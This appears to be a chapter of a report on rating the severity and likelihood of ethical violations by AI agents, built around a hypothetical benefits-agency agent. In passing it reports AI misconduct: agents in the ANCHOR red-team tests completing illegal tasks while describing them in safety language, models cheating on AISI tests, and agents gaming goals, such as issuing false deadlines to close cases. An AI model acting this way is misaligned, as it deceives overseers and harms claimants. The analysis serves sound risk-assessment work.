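Some laws and company policies define the gravest harms in numbers. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) summarises two such definitions. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The 2023 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI developer Anthropic's safety policy, set a much higher threshold. It covered devastation on a vast scale, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

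The financial figures in the two definitions differ by a factor of at least 100, so "catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Both definitions set thresholds far above the harm the benefits agent is likely to cause. If it wrongly suspended all 200,000 cases for a month, at £800 each, the loss would be £160 million, well short of $1 billion. The killing of one woman after a disclosure would also fall far below both thresholds. Lies and loss of privacy count only if they lead to deaths, injuries or financial damage. The SB 53 threshold applies to a single incident, so a thousand small incidents over ten years would not add up to a catastrophe.

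The definitions set high thresholds because they are meant to identify dangers that call for special precautions from the developers of powerful models. The thresholds become a problem if an organisation uses them as the top of its own severity scale. If level 5 of 5 began at 50 deaths, the agency would have to put nearly all the harm its agent could do to people in the bottom one or two levels.

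When a company has to set priorities, the United Nations principles instead treat severity as relative to the other impacts the company has identified. Violation B would then go to the top of the agency's list. But relative severity can't help with every decision, because even a company whose worst impact is trivial has a most severe impact, and its list can't be compared with another company's. The agency would do better to set its top level at the worst outcome its own agent could cause, the death of a claimant, and to describe every level in words an outsider can understand.

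### Rankings in place of numbers

People can often agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing by how much. AI Harmonics, a framework by Vei and colleagues, therefore requires only a ranking from the user. They tested it on data from AIAAC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Over four weeks in March and April 2024, experts labelled incidents by kind of harm and group affected, using nine categories for each, and produced 816 annotations.

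The test assigns severity ranks to groups of people, not to outcomes. Artists and content creators have the lowest rank, 1. Workers rank 5, users 6, vulnerable groups 7, government and the public sector 8, and the general public 9. Vei and colleagues describe this order as illustrative and invite users to replace it.

For each kind of harm, the method plots the rank of the affected groups against their cumulative share of the annotations and takes the area under the curve as the score. With nine groups, this equals the average rank minus one half, divided by nine. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of just over 8. Physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73. Autonomy scored 0.53, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

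The score measures how high the victims' group stands in the ranking. Vei and colleagues present it as a measure of how concentrated the most severe harms are, and conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. But a harm that falls entirely on artists would score 0.06 and one that falls entirely on the general public would score 0.94, although both are as concentrated as a harm can be. The score does not depend on what happened to the victims, so a death and a bruise count equally if the victims belong to the same group. If the benefits agency used this ranking, a misleading announcement to the general public would outrank the disclosure of a vulnerable woman's address.

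The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of ranking. When Vei and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could produce, political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, as did physical harm, while financial and business harm ranged only from 0.35 to 0.67. Smaller changes had less effect. Up to five random swaps between neighbouring ranks hardly changed the order of the harms, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, and deleting 80% of the annotations left the highest and lowest categories in place. These results are good evidence that small disagreements and missing data have little effect, but they don't test whether the original ranking was sensible.

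The method's results also depend on treating the gaps between ranks as equal when it averages them. Vei and colleagues correctly point out that giving the general public a 10 instead of a 9 changes nothing, because the method converts the user's numbers into evenly spaced ranks. However, the spacing itself can change which harm is worse. Suppose one harm falls half on artists (rank 1) and half on the general public (rank 9), and another falls only on users (rank 6). The averages are 5 and 6, so the second harm is worse. If the public's position were worth 12, the averages would be 6.5 and 6, and the first harm would be worse, even though the order of the groups is the same.

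The agency could still use the idea by ranking outcomes instead of people. AI Harmonics allows this when the data do not record who was affected. The agency might list five outcomes of a disclosed address, from "nobody noticed" to "death", and report the share of disclosures that led to an injury or worse. That share depends only on the order of the outcomes, so no one has to decide how much worse a death is than an injury.

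### A model as the judge of severity

An organisation that runs thousands of tests, or sends thousands of letters, cannot have people rate all of them. Song and Qi used a model to do the rating in ANCHOR, their system for testing AI agents that operate a computer through text commands. The tasks were illegal acts drawn from American court cases, and a second AI system played a persistent malicious user. A language model simulated the results of the agents' tools, so the tests harmed nobody.

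Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the record of each run and rated it from 0 to 100 for catastrophic risk. The rating measures how much harm the agent's work could enable if somebody deployed it successfully and kept it running. A score of 0 means at most a few thousand dollars in losses or harm to a few individuals, and 100 means hundreds of millions of dollars in losses or thousands of deaths. Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to ignore how immoral or illegal the task was.

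Song and Qi tested eight models. When the user made the illegal request directly, a substantial share of the runs in which the agent complied scored between 40 and 55. When the user persisted, in tests of 30 tasks per model, every model eventually complied. For Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, between 78% and 83% of the runs with the persistent user scored above 70, which Song and Qi associate with mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

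These scores are hard to take at face value, partly because the scale is inconsistent. The judge's instructions put losses of hundreds of millions of dollars at 100, but Song and Qi describe scores of 40 to 55 as corresponding to losses of hundreds of millions to billions.

Song and Qi also report no comparison between the model's severity scores and human ratings, although they checked 30 of the test tasks by hand. Among the judgments they did inspect, they found two GPT-5.2 runs that the automated judge had classed as refusals, although the agent had produced complete harmful work and described it in the language of safety. The same model rated severity, so disguised wording could distort its severity scores too.

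When Song and Qi gave the agent a more realistic working environment, with plausible files and internal applications, the average catastrophic risk score rose from 65.7 to 83.7, while the score for how much the agent helped fell from 98.6 to 88.2. They suggest that the risk score rose because the agent produced more complete and usable work, but realistic detail may simply make a judge imagine greater damage. Human ratings of the same runs would help distinguish these explanations.

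Human ratings are imperfect, however. Vei and colleagues cite research showing that editors of the AI Incident Database, another public collection, often rated the same incident's severity differently because they had incomplete information. A fair test of a model judge is whether it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The agency could have two caseworkers independently rate the same 200 letters, then compare the model's ratings with both sets. It could also borrow a technique from a different ANCHOR judge, which rates how far an agent exceeds its task. That judge compares each run with a fixed example scored 50, which should make scores more consistent than scoring without a reference.

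The ANCHOR scale would be useless for the benefits agent because violations A to C would all score close to 0. Even a killing after a disclosure counts as harm to "a few individuals". If the agency used a scale with levels suited to its own cases, it could reasonably use a model to pick out letters for a caseworker to read. It should not enter the model's score in the severity column without checking it.

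### Can deception, lost privacy and death share one scale?

Almost everyone agrees that a death is worse than a false deadline. It is much harder to say how many false deadlines are as bad as a death, or whether that question has an answer. Harms are incommensurable if no common measure expresses how much worse one is than another. Incommensurable harms may still be ranked, but a ranking is not enough to add them up.

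An assessor can convert all the dimensions of harm into a common unit, keep them on separate scales, or use the worst dimension's rating as the overall rating. The table rates the three violations each way, using invented figures. Violations A and C are rated on their typical outcomes. In A the claimant checks the deadline, and in C the suspended claimant gets by until the agency repays her. Violation B is rated on two outcomes, one in which the frightened woman moves house in a hurry and one in which she dies.

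| Violation | Common unit, per event | Separate scales, 0 to 5 | Worst dimension decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false deadline | £100 | Honesty 3 | 3 |
| B: disclosed address, typical outcome | £10,000 | Privacy 4, safety 3 | 4 |
| B: disclosed address, worst credible outcome | £2 million | Privacy 4, safety 5 | 5 |
| C: wrongful suspension | £800 | Income 3 | 3 |

A common unit allows any two kinds of violation to be compared. With these figures, a typical disclosure is as bad as 100 false deadlines. The best argument for a common unit is that the agency makes such comparisons anyway. If it spends £50,000 on checking deadlines and nothing on checking addresses, it has prioritised deadlines, and stating the figures at least lets people object to that choice.

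The objection to a common unit is that it allows sums that many people would reject. At £100 each, 20,000 false deadlines count as being as bad as a killing, even though that price covers only deadlines that caused claimants no loss. It is hard to believe that any number of such lies could be as bad as a woman's death. A price can also suggest that the agency may lie as long as it has budgeted for it. Similarly, under the United Nations principles, a company cannot offset a failure to respect human rights with other commitments, however good.

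With separate scales, the agency avoids these sums by rating honesty, privacy, safety and income separately and never combining them. This gives the most accurate record and shows which kind of safeguard each violation needs. But like a list of losses in different units, it often gives the agency no order of priority. Violation A is the worst of the three for honesty, B for privacy and safety, and C for income. Managers under pressure will probably compare the numbers anyway and treat a 3 for honesty as equal to a 3 for income, although nobody decided that they were equal.

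If the worst dimension decides severity, each violation is rated at the highest level it reaches on any scale. Minor effects can never add up to a major one, so the lies never outweigh the death. The objection is that this rule still needs a common scale, because somebody has to decide that level 4 for privacy is as bad as level 4 for safety. The rule also loses information, because a violation that reaches level 4 on every scale ties with one that reaches it on a single scale. In the table, the false deadline ties with the loss of a month's income.

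Rating each violation by its worst dimension is still the best choice for the agency's summary rating, provided the register also keeps the ratings on each separate scale. Matching levels across scales is a value judgement, but a much smaller one than setting a price for each harm. A panel that includes claimants could do the matching by discussing descriptions of a few dozen cases. People who can look at the separate ratings and give reasons then break any ties. Whether a severe but rare violation should come before a mild but frequent one still depends on what risks the agency is prepared to accept.

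### Typical and worst credible outcomes

The choice of outcome can matter more than the choice of scale. With the common unit, moving from the typical to the worst credible outcome makes violation B 200 times worse. A year's 100 wrongful suspensions, which total £80,000, are as bad as eight typical disclosures, but a single disclosure that ends in death is as bad as 25 years of wrongful suspensions. If the overall rating is that of the worst dimension, B rises only from 4 to 5. With separate scales, the safety rating rises from 3 to 5 and the privacy rating doesn't change, because the agent has disclosed the same address either way.

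An outcome is credible if the assessor can describe a realistic sequence of events that leads to it. For violation B the sequence is short, because the former partner has already been violent and now knows where she lives. He could conceivably burn down the street and kill 50 people, but that outcome would not be credible.

Rating every violation by its worst credible outcome would give almost all of them high scores, so the scores would do little to distinguish them. A claimant who believes the false deadline might give up her claim and lose her home, and a claimant whose payment stops might lose hers too. If the agency rates eviction at 4 for income, violations A, B and C score 4, 5 and 4, and after a few dozen more entries the register would contain little except 4s and 5s. Rating every violation by its typical outcome instead would leave the death in violation B out of the register.

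The agency should therefore give violation B two lines, each with its own likelihood. Suppose the agent discloses ten addresses a year, and one disclosure in 500 leads to a killing. The typical outcome then happens about ten times a year and a death about once in 50 years. A register that puts "death" in the severity column and "ten a year" in the likelihood column overstates the risk of death by a factor of 500. This mistake is common enough to check for, because the likelihood column usually describes the event and the severity column describes what might follow from it. Probabilistic risk assessment extends the same idea to several bands of severity, each with its own frequency.

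## What it means for an AI system to be unpredictable

The agency's register now gives violation B, the disclosed address, a likelihood of about ten a year. An auditor could fairly ask where that invented figure comes from, since nobody at the agency can say which letter the agent will get wrong. An AI system is unpredictable to the extent that the assessor cannot say beforehand what it will do in a given situation, so unpredictability depends on the assessor's knowledge as well as on the system. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe a spectrum from entirely predictable to completely unpredictable, and expect real weapons to fall in between.

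People also use the word for at least four different problems, and more testing helps with some of them much more than with others.

### Four kinds of unpredictability

One kind of unpredictability is random variation between runs. A language model produces text in small pieces, and most products choose each piece partly at random from the most likely candidates. If the assessor gave the benefits agent the same file 1,000 times, it might write a correct letter 997 times and give a false deadline three times (invented figures). More testing would not stop the variation, but it would give her a more exact estimate of the rate, whereas one correct run per file would give her very little information.

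A system can also be sensitive to inputs that nobody has tested. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, repeats AI researchers' example of a cleaning robot whose habits, learned on a factory floor, could be dangerous in an office. Johnson (2017), in *The Past is no Predictor of the Future*, a talk on air traffic management, listed similar limits of the self-driving cars of the time, including trouble with temporary road signs and with local customs about who goes first at a junction. The benefits agent might handle thousands of typed letters well but misread a photograph of a handwritten one.

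More testing reduces this problem only if the assessor adds new kinds of input, because repeating the old tests only measures the old behaviour more precisely. Her tests can never cover every situation, since claimants keep writing in about ones that no tester imagined. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) links the uncertainty in assessing automated driving to this combination of AI and an open setting.

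A system may also have failure modes that nobody has thought of, so the assessor does not know to test for them. Johnson, a computing scientist at the University of Glasgow, gave an example that involves no AI. An air traffic centre had batteries to cover the few seconds before its generator started. Lightning kept interrupting the mains, and the batteries drained a little each time without recharging in between, until the power failed with no backup. A test with a single power cut would have found nothing wrong. Open-ended testing, in which people go looking for problems, uncovers some failures of this kind, but it cannot show that none remain.

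Finally, a system may pursue a goal in a way its developers did not expect. If developers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. The false deadline in violation A could arise in the same way, because an agent with the goal of closing cases will find that false deadlines close them. Testing catches this if the assessor reads how the agent closed each case. If she counts only closed cases, the false deadlines improve the agent's score, and more of the same testing increases her confidence in the agent even though its behavior is worse.

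An AI system can take unpredictable steps to a predictable result, and those steps need not be bad. When AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat a top human player of the board game Go in 2016, a spectator could have expected it to win without being able to guess its next move. The steps it took hardly mattered, since only legal moves are possible in Go. In benefits work, however, the agent can wrong a claimant on the way to a correct decision, so its steps matter a great deal.

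The most famous military example of unpredictable AI, a simulated drone that turned on its operator, is false. News outlets around the world repeated the story, but a commentary in War on the Rocks points out that the simulation never took place and that a retraction followed within a day. The commentary still treats novel and dangerous behaviour as a real concern in testing weapons.

### Chance in the system and ignorance in the assessor

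Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, use a fair die to show what full knowledge of a risk looks like. The player knows every possible outcome and its probability, so chance is the only reason she can't be sure of the next roll. Risk analysts call this "aleatory" uncertainty. If the die is loaded and she doesn't know how, she is also uncertain about the odds, which is called "epistemic" uncertainty. A few hundred rolls would remove most of her epistemic uncertainty, but the outcome of each roll would still depend on chance.

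Chance and unpredictability need different remedies, because a system can be almost free of chance and still be unpredictable. A developer can remove most of the chance by setting the agent to pick the most likely piece of text every time, so that it writes much the same letter each time it gets the same file. But the assessor still won't know what the letter says until she runs the agent on that file.

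Blanchard and colleagues note that mathematicians have been proving limits on the prediction of artificial systems since the 1950s, and cite work by Rice. Rice proved that, for a given question about what a program will compute, no single method gives the right answer for every possible program. People can still learn a great deal about one program by running it.

Engineers sometimes also use "non-determinism" to mean that software's behaviour changes over time as it learns, as Johnson (2016) does in *Techniques for Supporting the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, a coursework brief for his students. An assessor's knowledge of such software can become wrong within months. The agency should find out whether its agent keeps notes from earlier cases, because if it does, its behaviour may change without anybody updating it.

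A familiar grid sorts questions by whether the assessor has asked them and whether anyone knows the answers. The entries for the benefits agent are invented examples.

| | Somebody has the answer | Nobody has the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The assessor has asked** | Known known: on ordinary files, the agent wrongly suspends 1 case in 2,000 | Known unknown: how often the agent would release an address to a former partner who posed as a support worker |
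| **The assessor has not asked** | Unknown known: a long-serving caseworker knows that old joint claims keep both partners' letters in one file | Unknown unknown: nobody can give an example in advance |

Examples of unknown unknowns can only come from hindsight. UNIDIR repeats a story, possibly apocryphal, about an image-recognition system that its makers trained to spot tanks but that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Nobody had thought to ask whether it was sorting the pictures by weather. Unknown knowns are the easiest to deal with, since the assessor only has to talk to the caseworkers and read the supplier's documents.

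Writers define "known unknown" differently. Zanotti and colleagues use it for situations where people can assign meaningful probabilities to the bad outcomes, as with dice. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR report on military systems, uses it for failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Someone who knows only that something will go wrong is much worse off than someone who knows the odds. If the agency writes "known unknown" in its register, it should also say whether it doesn't know the rate of failure or the kind.

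### The case against stating any likelihood

Some of the best-known doubts about risk assessment for AI come from safety engineering. In *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, Johnson (2018) observes that likelihood and consequence have guided the use of limited safety resources for more than forty years. He argues that AI makes both hard to reason about, because a control system has to respond to new situations using old training data. In a 2017 talk, he summed up the concern as "The Death of Risk Assessment" and compared the assessor to someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white.

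A sceptic can build these doubts into a general argument:

1. To state a probability, an assessor needs a list of the possible outcomes, and either observed frequencies or a model that she has good reason to trust.
2. For an unpredictable autonomous system the list is incomplete, because some failures have not occurred to anyone.
3. The frequencies come from the past, while the system will meet new situations, and nobody understands its workings well enough to supply a trusted model.
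4. The assessor therefore cannot state how likely a violation is.
5. A risk score combines severity with likelihood, so any score for such a system is empty.

For violation B, the assessor can meet the demand for a list without listing every way an address could get out. A letter either reveals a protected address or it doesn't, and those two outcomes cover every case. The list also gets shorter because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, a system's hardware and software limit its possible actions. For example, an agent that cannot send letters cannot disclose anything by letter. The sceptic is still right about violations that nobody has named, so the agency can estimate the likelihood of violation B but not of "any ethical violation at all".

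The first premise also assumes that probabilities have to come from frequencies or models. Many statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold without either. That answers the premise as worded but doesn't help the agency much. A manager who has never seen the agent at work can believe that it lies in 1 letter in 1,000, but the auditor learns only what she believes, not how often the agent lies. A belief needs evidence to be worth recording, so the argument depends on the third premise.

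### Unpredictable acts and stable rates

An insurer can set a premium without knowing which houses will burn down next year, because the number of fires among a million houses changes little from year to year. An assessor might similarly be able to estimate how many claimants the benefits agent will wrongly suspend without being able to predict any single suspension. Suppose, as before, that the agent wrongly suspends about 100 claimants a year. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the count should fall between roughly 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20.

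In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Daniel Trusilo raises the possibility, without offering measurements, that individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. Whether the system is predictable would then depend on whether one assesses the drones or the swarm. He uses "reliable" to mean reliable at achieving the swarm's objective, and a swarm that always destroys its target may still kill bystanders at an unknown rate.

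The insurance comparison fails when many mistakes happen at once. On the blog Safe Autonomy (2019), the engineer Philip Koopman writes that it is clearly incorrect to assume in general that exceptional events affect the vehicles in a fleet independently. Clock changes, blizzards, Halloween costumes and coordinated security attacks all affect many vehicles at once. A faulty update could likewise affect many claimants. Suppose the agent never makes isolated mistakes, but each year there is a 1 in 10 chance that an update makes it wrongly suspend 1,000 people. The average is still 100 wrongful suspensions a year, but in nine years out of ten the agency would count none and think the problem solved.

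Violation rates also change when the model, the tools or the setting change, and past rates are then a poor guide to future ones. A supplier may replace the model behind the agent overnight. If the agency lets the agent send e-mail as well as post, an address disclosed by e-mail arrives in seconds and nobody in the post room can stop it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) raises the same problem with settings, warning that weapons using civilian models may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions.

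The sceptic's best point is that a measured rate applies only to one model, with one set of tools, in one setting. Within those limits, it can be good evidence. Johnson's own slides report that Google's self-driving cars had covered well over a million miles with 14 minor collisions, only one of them the car's fault. Those figures help estimate the rate of minor collisions but are nearly useless for estimating the rate of deaths, because even human drivers average far more than a million miles between fatal crashes.

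The assessor doesn't always need a point value either, because an upper bound or a range may be enough. If 400 of the agency's files hold a protected address (another invented figure), then no more than 400 claimants can suffer violation B, whatever the agent does. Testing can lower that ceiling, since statistical methods can turn a run of tests without violations into an upper bound. Suppose the agency would take those files away from the agent if it expected more than one disclosure a year. An estimate of 3 to 50 a year would settle the question as well as an exact figure of ten, but an estimate of one a decade to 50 a year would not, because it falls on both sides of the threshold. A single score in the register would hide that uncertainty.

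So the fourth and fifth steps of the argument don't hold in general. They hold where the range is too wide to support a choice between the available decisions, or where the agent's circumstances have changed so much that the old range no longer applies.

Johnson's slides give another reason to resist the wholesale conclusion. He says that assessors could never estimate the probability of software bugs, and that few experts are happy with the methods for estimating human error. The older assessments were probably still useful despite their weak numbers, because assessors who had to look for hazards found some and removed them. To sustain hazard analysis, Johnson suggested placing bounds on non-determinism, testing against adversarial scenarios and keeping autonomous systems apart from other traffic. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025),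 a presentation from the science division of Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out to adapt traditional risk assessment to autonomous systems in industry.

### Analysing uncertainty alongside risk

Zanotti and colleagues want assessors to accept that some uncertainty can't be quantified, and to analyse it anyway. They use the term "severe uncertainty" for cases where people can foresee the outcomes but not their probabilities. Their example is someone who tricks a general-purpose model into writing malicious software. Anyone who knows that the model can write code can foresee this, but it isn't clear how to estimate its probability before millions of people are using the model.

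Where assessors can quantify their uncertainty, the chapter points to methods such as probability intervals and second-order probabilities, which express how likely each candidate probability is to be the right one. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that developers struggle to anticipate what might go wrong, who will be affected and how vulnerable those people will be. Disaster planners treat these three components of risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

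Separating the components is useful even when the assessor has no probability estimate. In a companion article, *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) compare AI with a volcano. Nobody can prevent an eruption, but a government can prepare shelters and refuse permission to build nearby. Similarly, a regulator can keep language models out of medical diagnosis without knowing how often they would misdiagnose, and a developer can limit the first release to a small number of users.

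Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that small releases can miss risks that appear only when a system is in wide use. Larger trials might reveal these risks but would put more people in danger. A pilot with 50 claimants would not show the benefits agency what happens once fraudsters learn to imitate the agent's letters, because nobody would bother to imitate letters that only 50 people receive. Zanotti and colleagues therefore put continuous monitoring at the centre of their approach.

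Their case is strongest for a developer who releases a model to the public and weaker for an organisation that uses the same model for one job. The agency knows how many cases its agent handles, can count the files with protected addresses and has records of which claimants are vulnerable. Its severe uncertainty is mostly about the hazard, meaning what the agent will do with an unusual letter. The chapter also gives no test for deciding when uncertainty is too severe to quantify, so an agency could call its uncertainty "severe" simply to avoid measuring it.

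### Autonomous weapons

On a common definition, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once it is launched. Such weapons are the hardest case for estimating the likelihood of ethical violations. They have to work in places their designers have never seen, against an enemy trying to confuse them, and their errors can kill people. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI weapons to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and latent failure modes.

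In a 2016 paper on accidents, UNIDIR defined them as harm to unintended people, or at an unintended time or place. Diplomats had mostly been discussing who would be responsible when a weapon broke the laws of war. UNIDIR warned that weapons could also fail in ways that no rule about responsibility would prevent. It drew on research into complex, tightly coupled systems, in which a fault in one part affects the next with no slack, and operators may not understand a failure until it is too late. During the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant worked.

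Several common remedies looked weak to UNIDIR:

- Backup systems add parts that can interact in unexpected ways, and can encourage operators to take more risks.
- A human supervisor may not see what the weapon is doing, or may trust it too much.
- Testing is "a long way from formal verification", meaning mathematical proof that software will behave as specified. Google's cars had by then driven more than two million kilometres and the company still wanted more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an equivalent for weapons that choose their own targets.

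Military commanders may not want a predictable weapon, because the enemy could predict it too. They may also prefer radio silence to a link that lets an operator shut the weapon down.

This is a good argument that accidents will happen, but it gives little indication of how often. The evidence comes from reactors, spacecraft and aircraft autopilots, because few if any weapons at the time were autonomous in any general way. Aviation also has accidents that nobody foresaw, and people reasonably continue to fly. A later UNIDIR publication, *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), warns that poor or biased data may lead to unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen either.

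In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended ruling out unpredictable autonomous weapons, largely because their effects would be indiscriminate. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban would need a threshold. They also think predictability should not be the only criterion, because a highly unpredictable system that can do almost no damage might be acceptable.

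Their alternative adapts a framework from climate science with four components. Hazard includes how much an autonomous weapon does without supervision, whether it learns in use, the size of its warhead, and its range. Exposure covers the people, buildings and natural resources within reach, as well as legal principles such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Vulnerability includes whether civilians can leave the area. Response covers safeguards such as remote deactivation, limits on where and how long the weapon operates, and liability rules. The components can also trigger one another, as when one malfunction leads to a series of unintended attacks.

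An assessor can find out most of this without predicting any particular action. She may not know what the weapon will attack, but she can know how large the explosion would be, how far the weapon can travel and how many civilians live within that distance. The model therefore accounts for unforeseeable behaviour mainly by describing the damage it could do and the means of limiting that damage.

A violation that is hard to predict still needs a likelihood, which Blanchard and colleagues divide into five equal bands from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). To account for ignorance, they follow the risk researcher Terje Aven in rating the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak and adjusting the probability accordingly. The rating depends on the available data, the soundness of the assumptions and the agreement among experts. In their example, the probability of a weapon's targeting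 errors is in the lowest band but rests on weak knowledge, while the probability of a hostile attempt to deceive the weapon is one band higher and rests on strong knowledge. After the adjustment, the two risks could count as equal.

This is a sensible answer to part of the sceptic's complaint, because readers can see which estimates rest on weak knowledge. But the paper gives no rule for how much weak knowledge should change a probability, and its sample matrix rates a "serious" harm "negligible" in the lowest probability band and "high" in the next. The lowest band also covers probabilities from zero to one in five, where most disputes about unlawful killing would fall. Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a starting point, and one for actual use would need much finer bands at the bottom.

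When we know too little to defend any band, moving up one band is arbitrary. The remaining choice is who has to prove what. One option in UNIDIR's paper is to prohibit autonomous weapons until those who want to introduce them have demonstrated their safety. That puts the burden of ignorance on the people who could reduce it, which seems right when the alternative is to leave it with civilians.

The benefits agency can borrow from both approaches for violation B. It can hide protected addresses from the agent, so that the agent cannot disclose them by any route it finds. If the agent has to see some addresses, the agency can keep its estimate of ten a year and record that the knowledge behind it is weak because, say, its tests included only 30 files with a protected address and no letters from former partners. The entry should also name the model version and the tools the testers used, since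 if either changes, the agency will have no current estimate until somebody tests the agent again.

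## Estimating how often an agent will do wrong

The agency's estimate of ten disclosed addresses a year is based on weak evidence, and the most direct way to improve it is to test the agent. Suppose a team runs the agent on 300 test files, reads every resulting letter and decision, and finds 12 false deadlines (violation A), no disclosed addresses (violation B) and three wrongful suspensions (violation C).

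### From test counts to a yearly figure

Dividing each count by 300 gives a rate of 4% for false deadlines and 1% for wrongful suspensions. At those rates, the agent would produce 8,000 false deadlines and 2,000 wrongful suspensions over the 200,000 cases it handles in a year. A second set of 300 files would have given somewhat different counts, so the team should report an interval with each rate, usually a 95% confidence interval. The method for computing this interval captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials.

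| Violation (invented figures) | Found in 300 runs | Rate | 95% interval | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false deadline | 12 | 4% | 2% to 7% | 4,000 to 14,000 |
| C: wrongful suspension | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 400 to 5,800 |
| B: disclosed address | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1% | 0 to 2,000 |

The team never saw violation B, but it can still estimate an upper limit on its rate. Suppose the agent has a chance p of disclosing an address in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of 300 runs without a disclosure is then (1 − p)^300, which falls as p rises. The team sets the upper limit at the value of p for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives a limit of just under 1%. If the rate were higher, the team would probably have seen at least one disclosure.

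After n clean runs, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Ruling out rare events therefore takes many runs. To bring the limit for violation B down to one case a year out of 200,000, the team would need 600,000 clean runs, three times the agent's annual caseload.

All the yearly figures assume that the test files resemble the real caseload, but test teams often choose difficult files on purpose. The trial suggests 2,000 wrongful suspensions a year, but the agency's earlier assumption of 100 could still be right. If all 300 test files were of a difficult kind that makes up 5% of the caseload, and the agent never wrongly suspends anyone on an easy file, then it makes the mistake in 1% of 10,000 difficult cases, or 100 a year. The team should therefore record how it chose the files, and also test some ordinary ones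 to check how often the agent makes the mistake on them.

The denominator for violation B is wrong in another way, because only 400 of the agency's files hold a protected address. Suppose that 30 of the 300 test files held one. The agent had no chance to commit violation B in the other 270 runs, so the limit is 3/30, or 10%, and 10% of 400 files is 40 disclosures a year. Counting only the files with protected addresses lowers the limit from 2,000 disclosures a year to 40 without another test. But the agency had decided to take those files away from the agent if it expected more than one disclosure a year, and the trial can't rule out 40. To bring the limit down to one, the team would need 1,200 clean runs on files with protected addresses.

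The choice of denominator causes similar problems in published tests. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, reports the share of runs with at least one safety violation. That share rose from 12% for the shortest tasks to 60% for the longest in one set of tasks, and stayed below 11% in another set that had no long tasks. The benchmark also measures how long the robot spends in an unsafe state. This time did not fall per run as tasks got longer, but it did fall per safety-relevant event, only because long tasks contain more such events. If the benefits agency switched from counting violations per case to counting them per letter, its rate could halve without any change in the agent.

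A count of violations also depends on how well the testers can detect them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as pursuing the goal through a step that the rules forbid or that is outside the task. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI used an automated monitor to find the attempts and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

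The agency can correct for the checker's misses if it knows how often they happen. Its team could plant 100 letters with known false deadlines among the test letters and see how many the checker finds. If it finds 75, the 12 false deadlines it found in the trial imply about 16 in total, which raises the estimated rate from 4% to 5.3%. The same correction applies to a clean result. If a checker catches only three in four disclosures, 1,200 clean runs provide about as much evidence as 900 clean runs with a perfect checker.

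All the intervals assume independent runs. El Filali and Bedar warn that files or cached data left over from one run can make several later runs fail together, or can help the agent and inflate its score, so they recommend starting every trial in a clean environment. The choice of files affects independence too. Running ten files 30 times each also gives 300 runs, but they would show how much the agent varies on those ten files and very little about the other 199,990.

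### Many steps, one violation

Some assessors start from the chance of a violation at each step an agent takes. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the arithmetic banks use for loan defaults, replacing the probability that a borrower defaults with the probability that an agent takes at least one harmful action during a session.

If the chance of a violation at each step is h, the chance of getting through one step without a violation is 1 − h. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through T steps without one is (1 − h)^T, so the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − h)^T. The table uses h = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

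| Steps without review | Chance of at least one violation | Expected number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 18.1% | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

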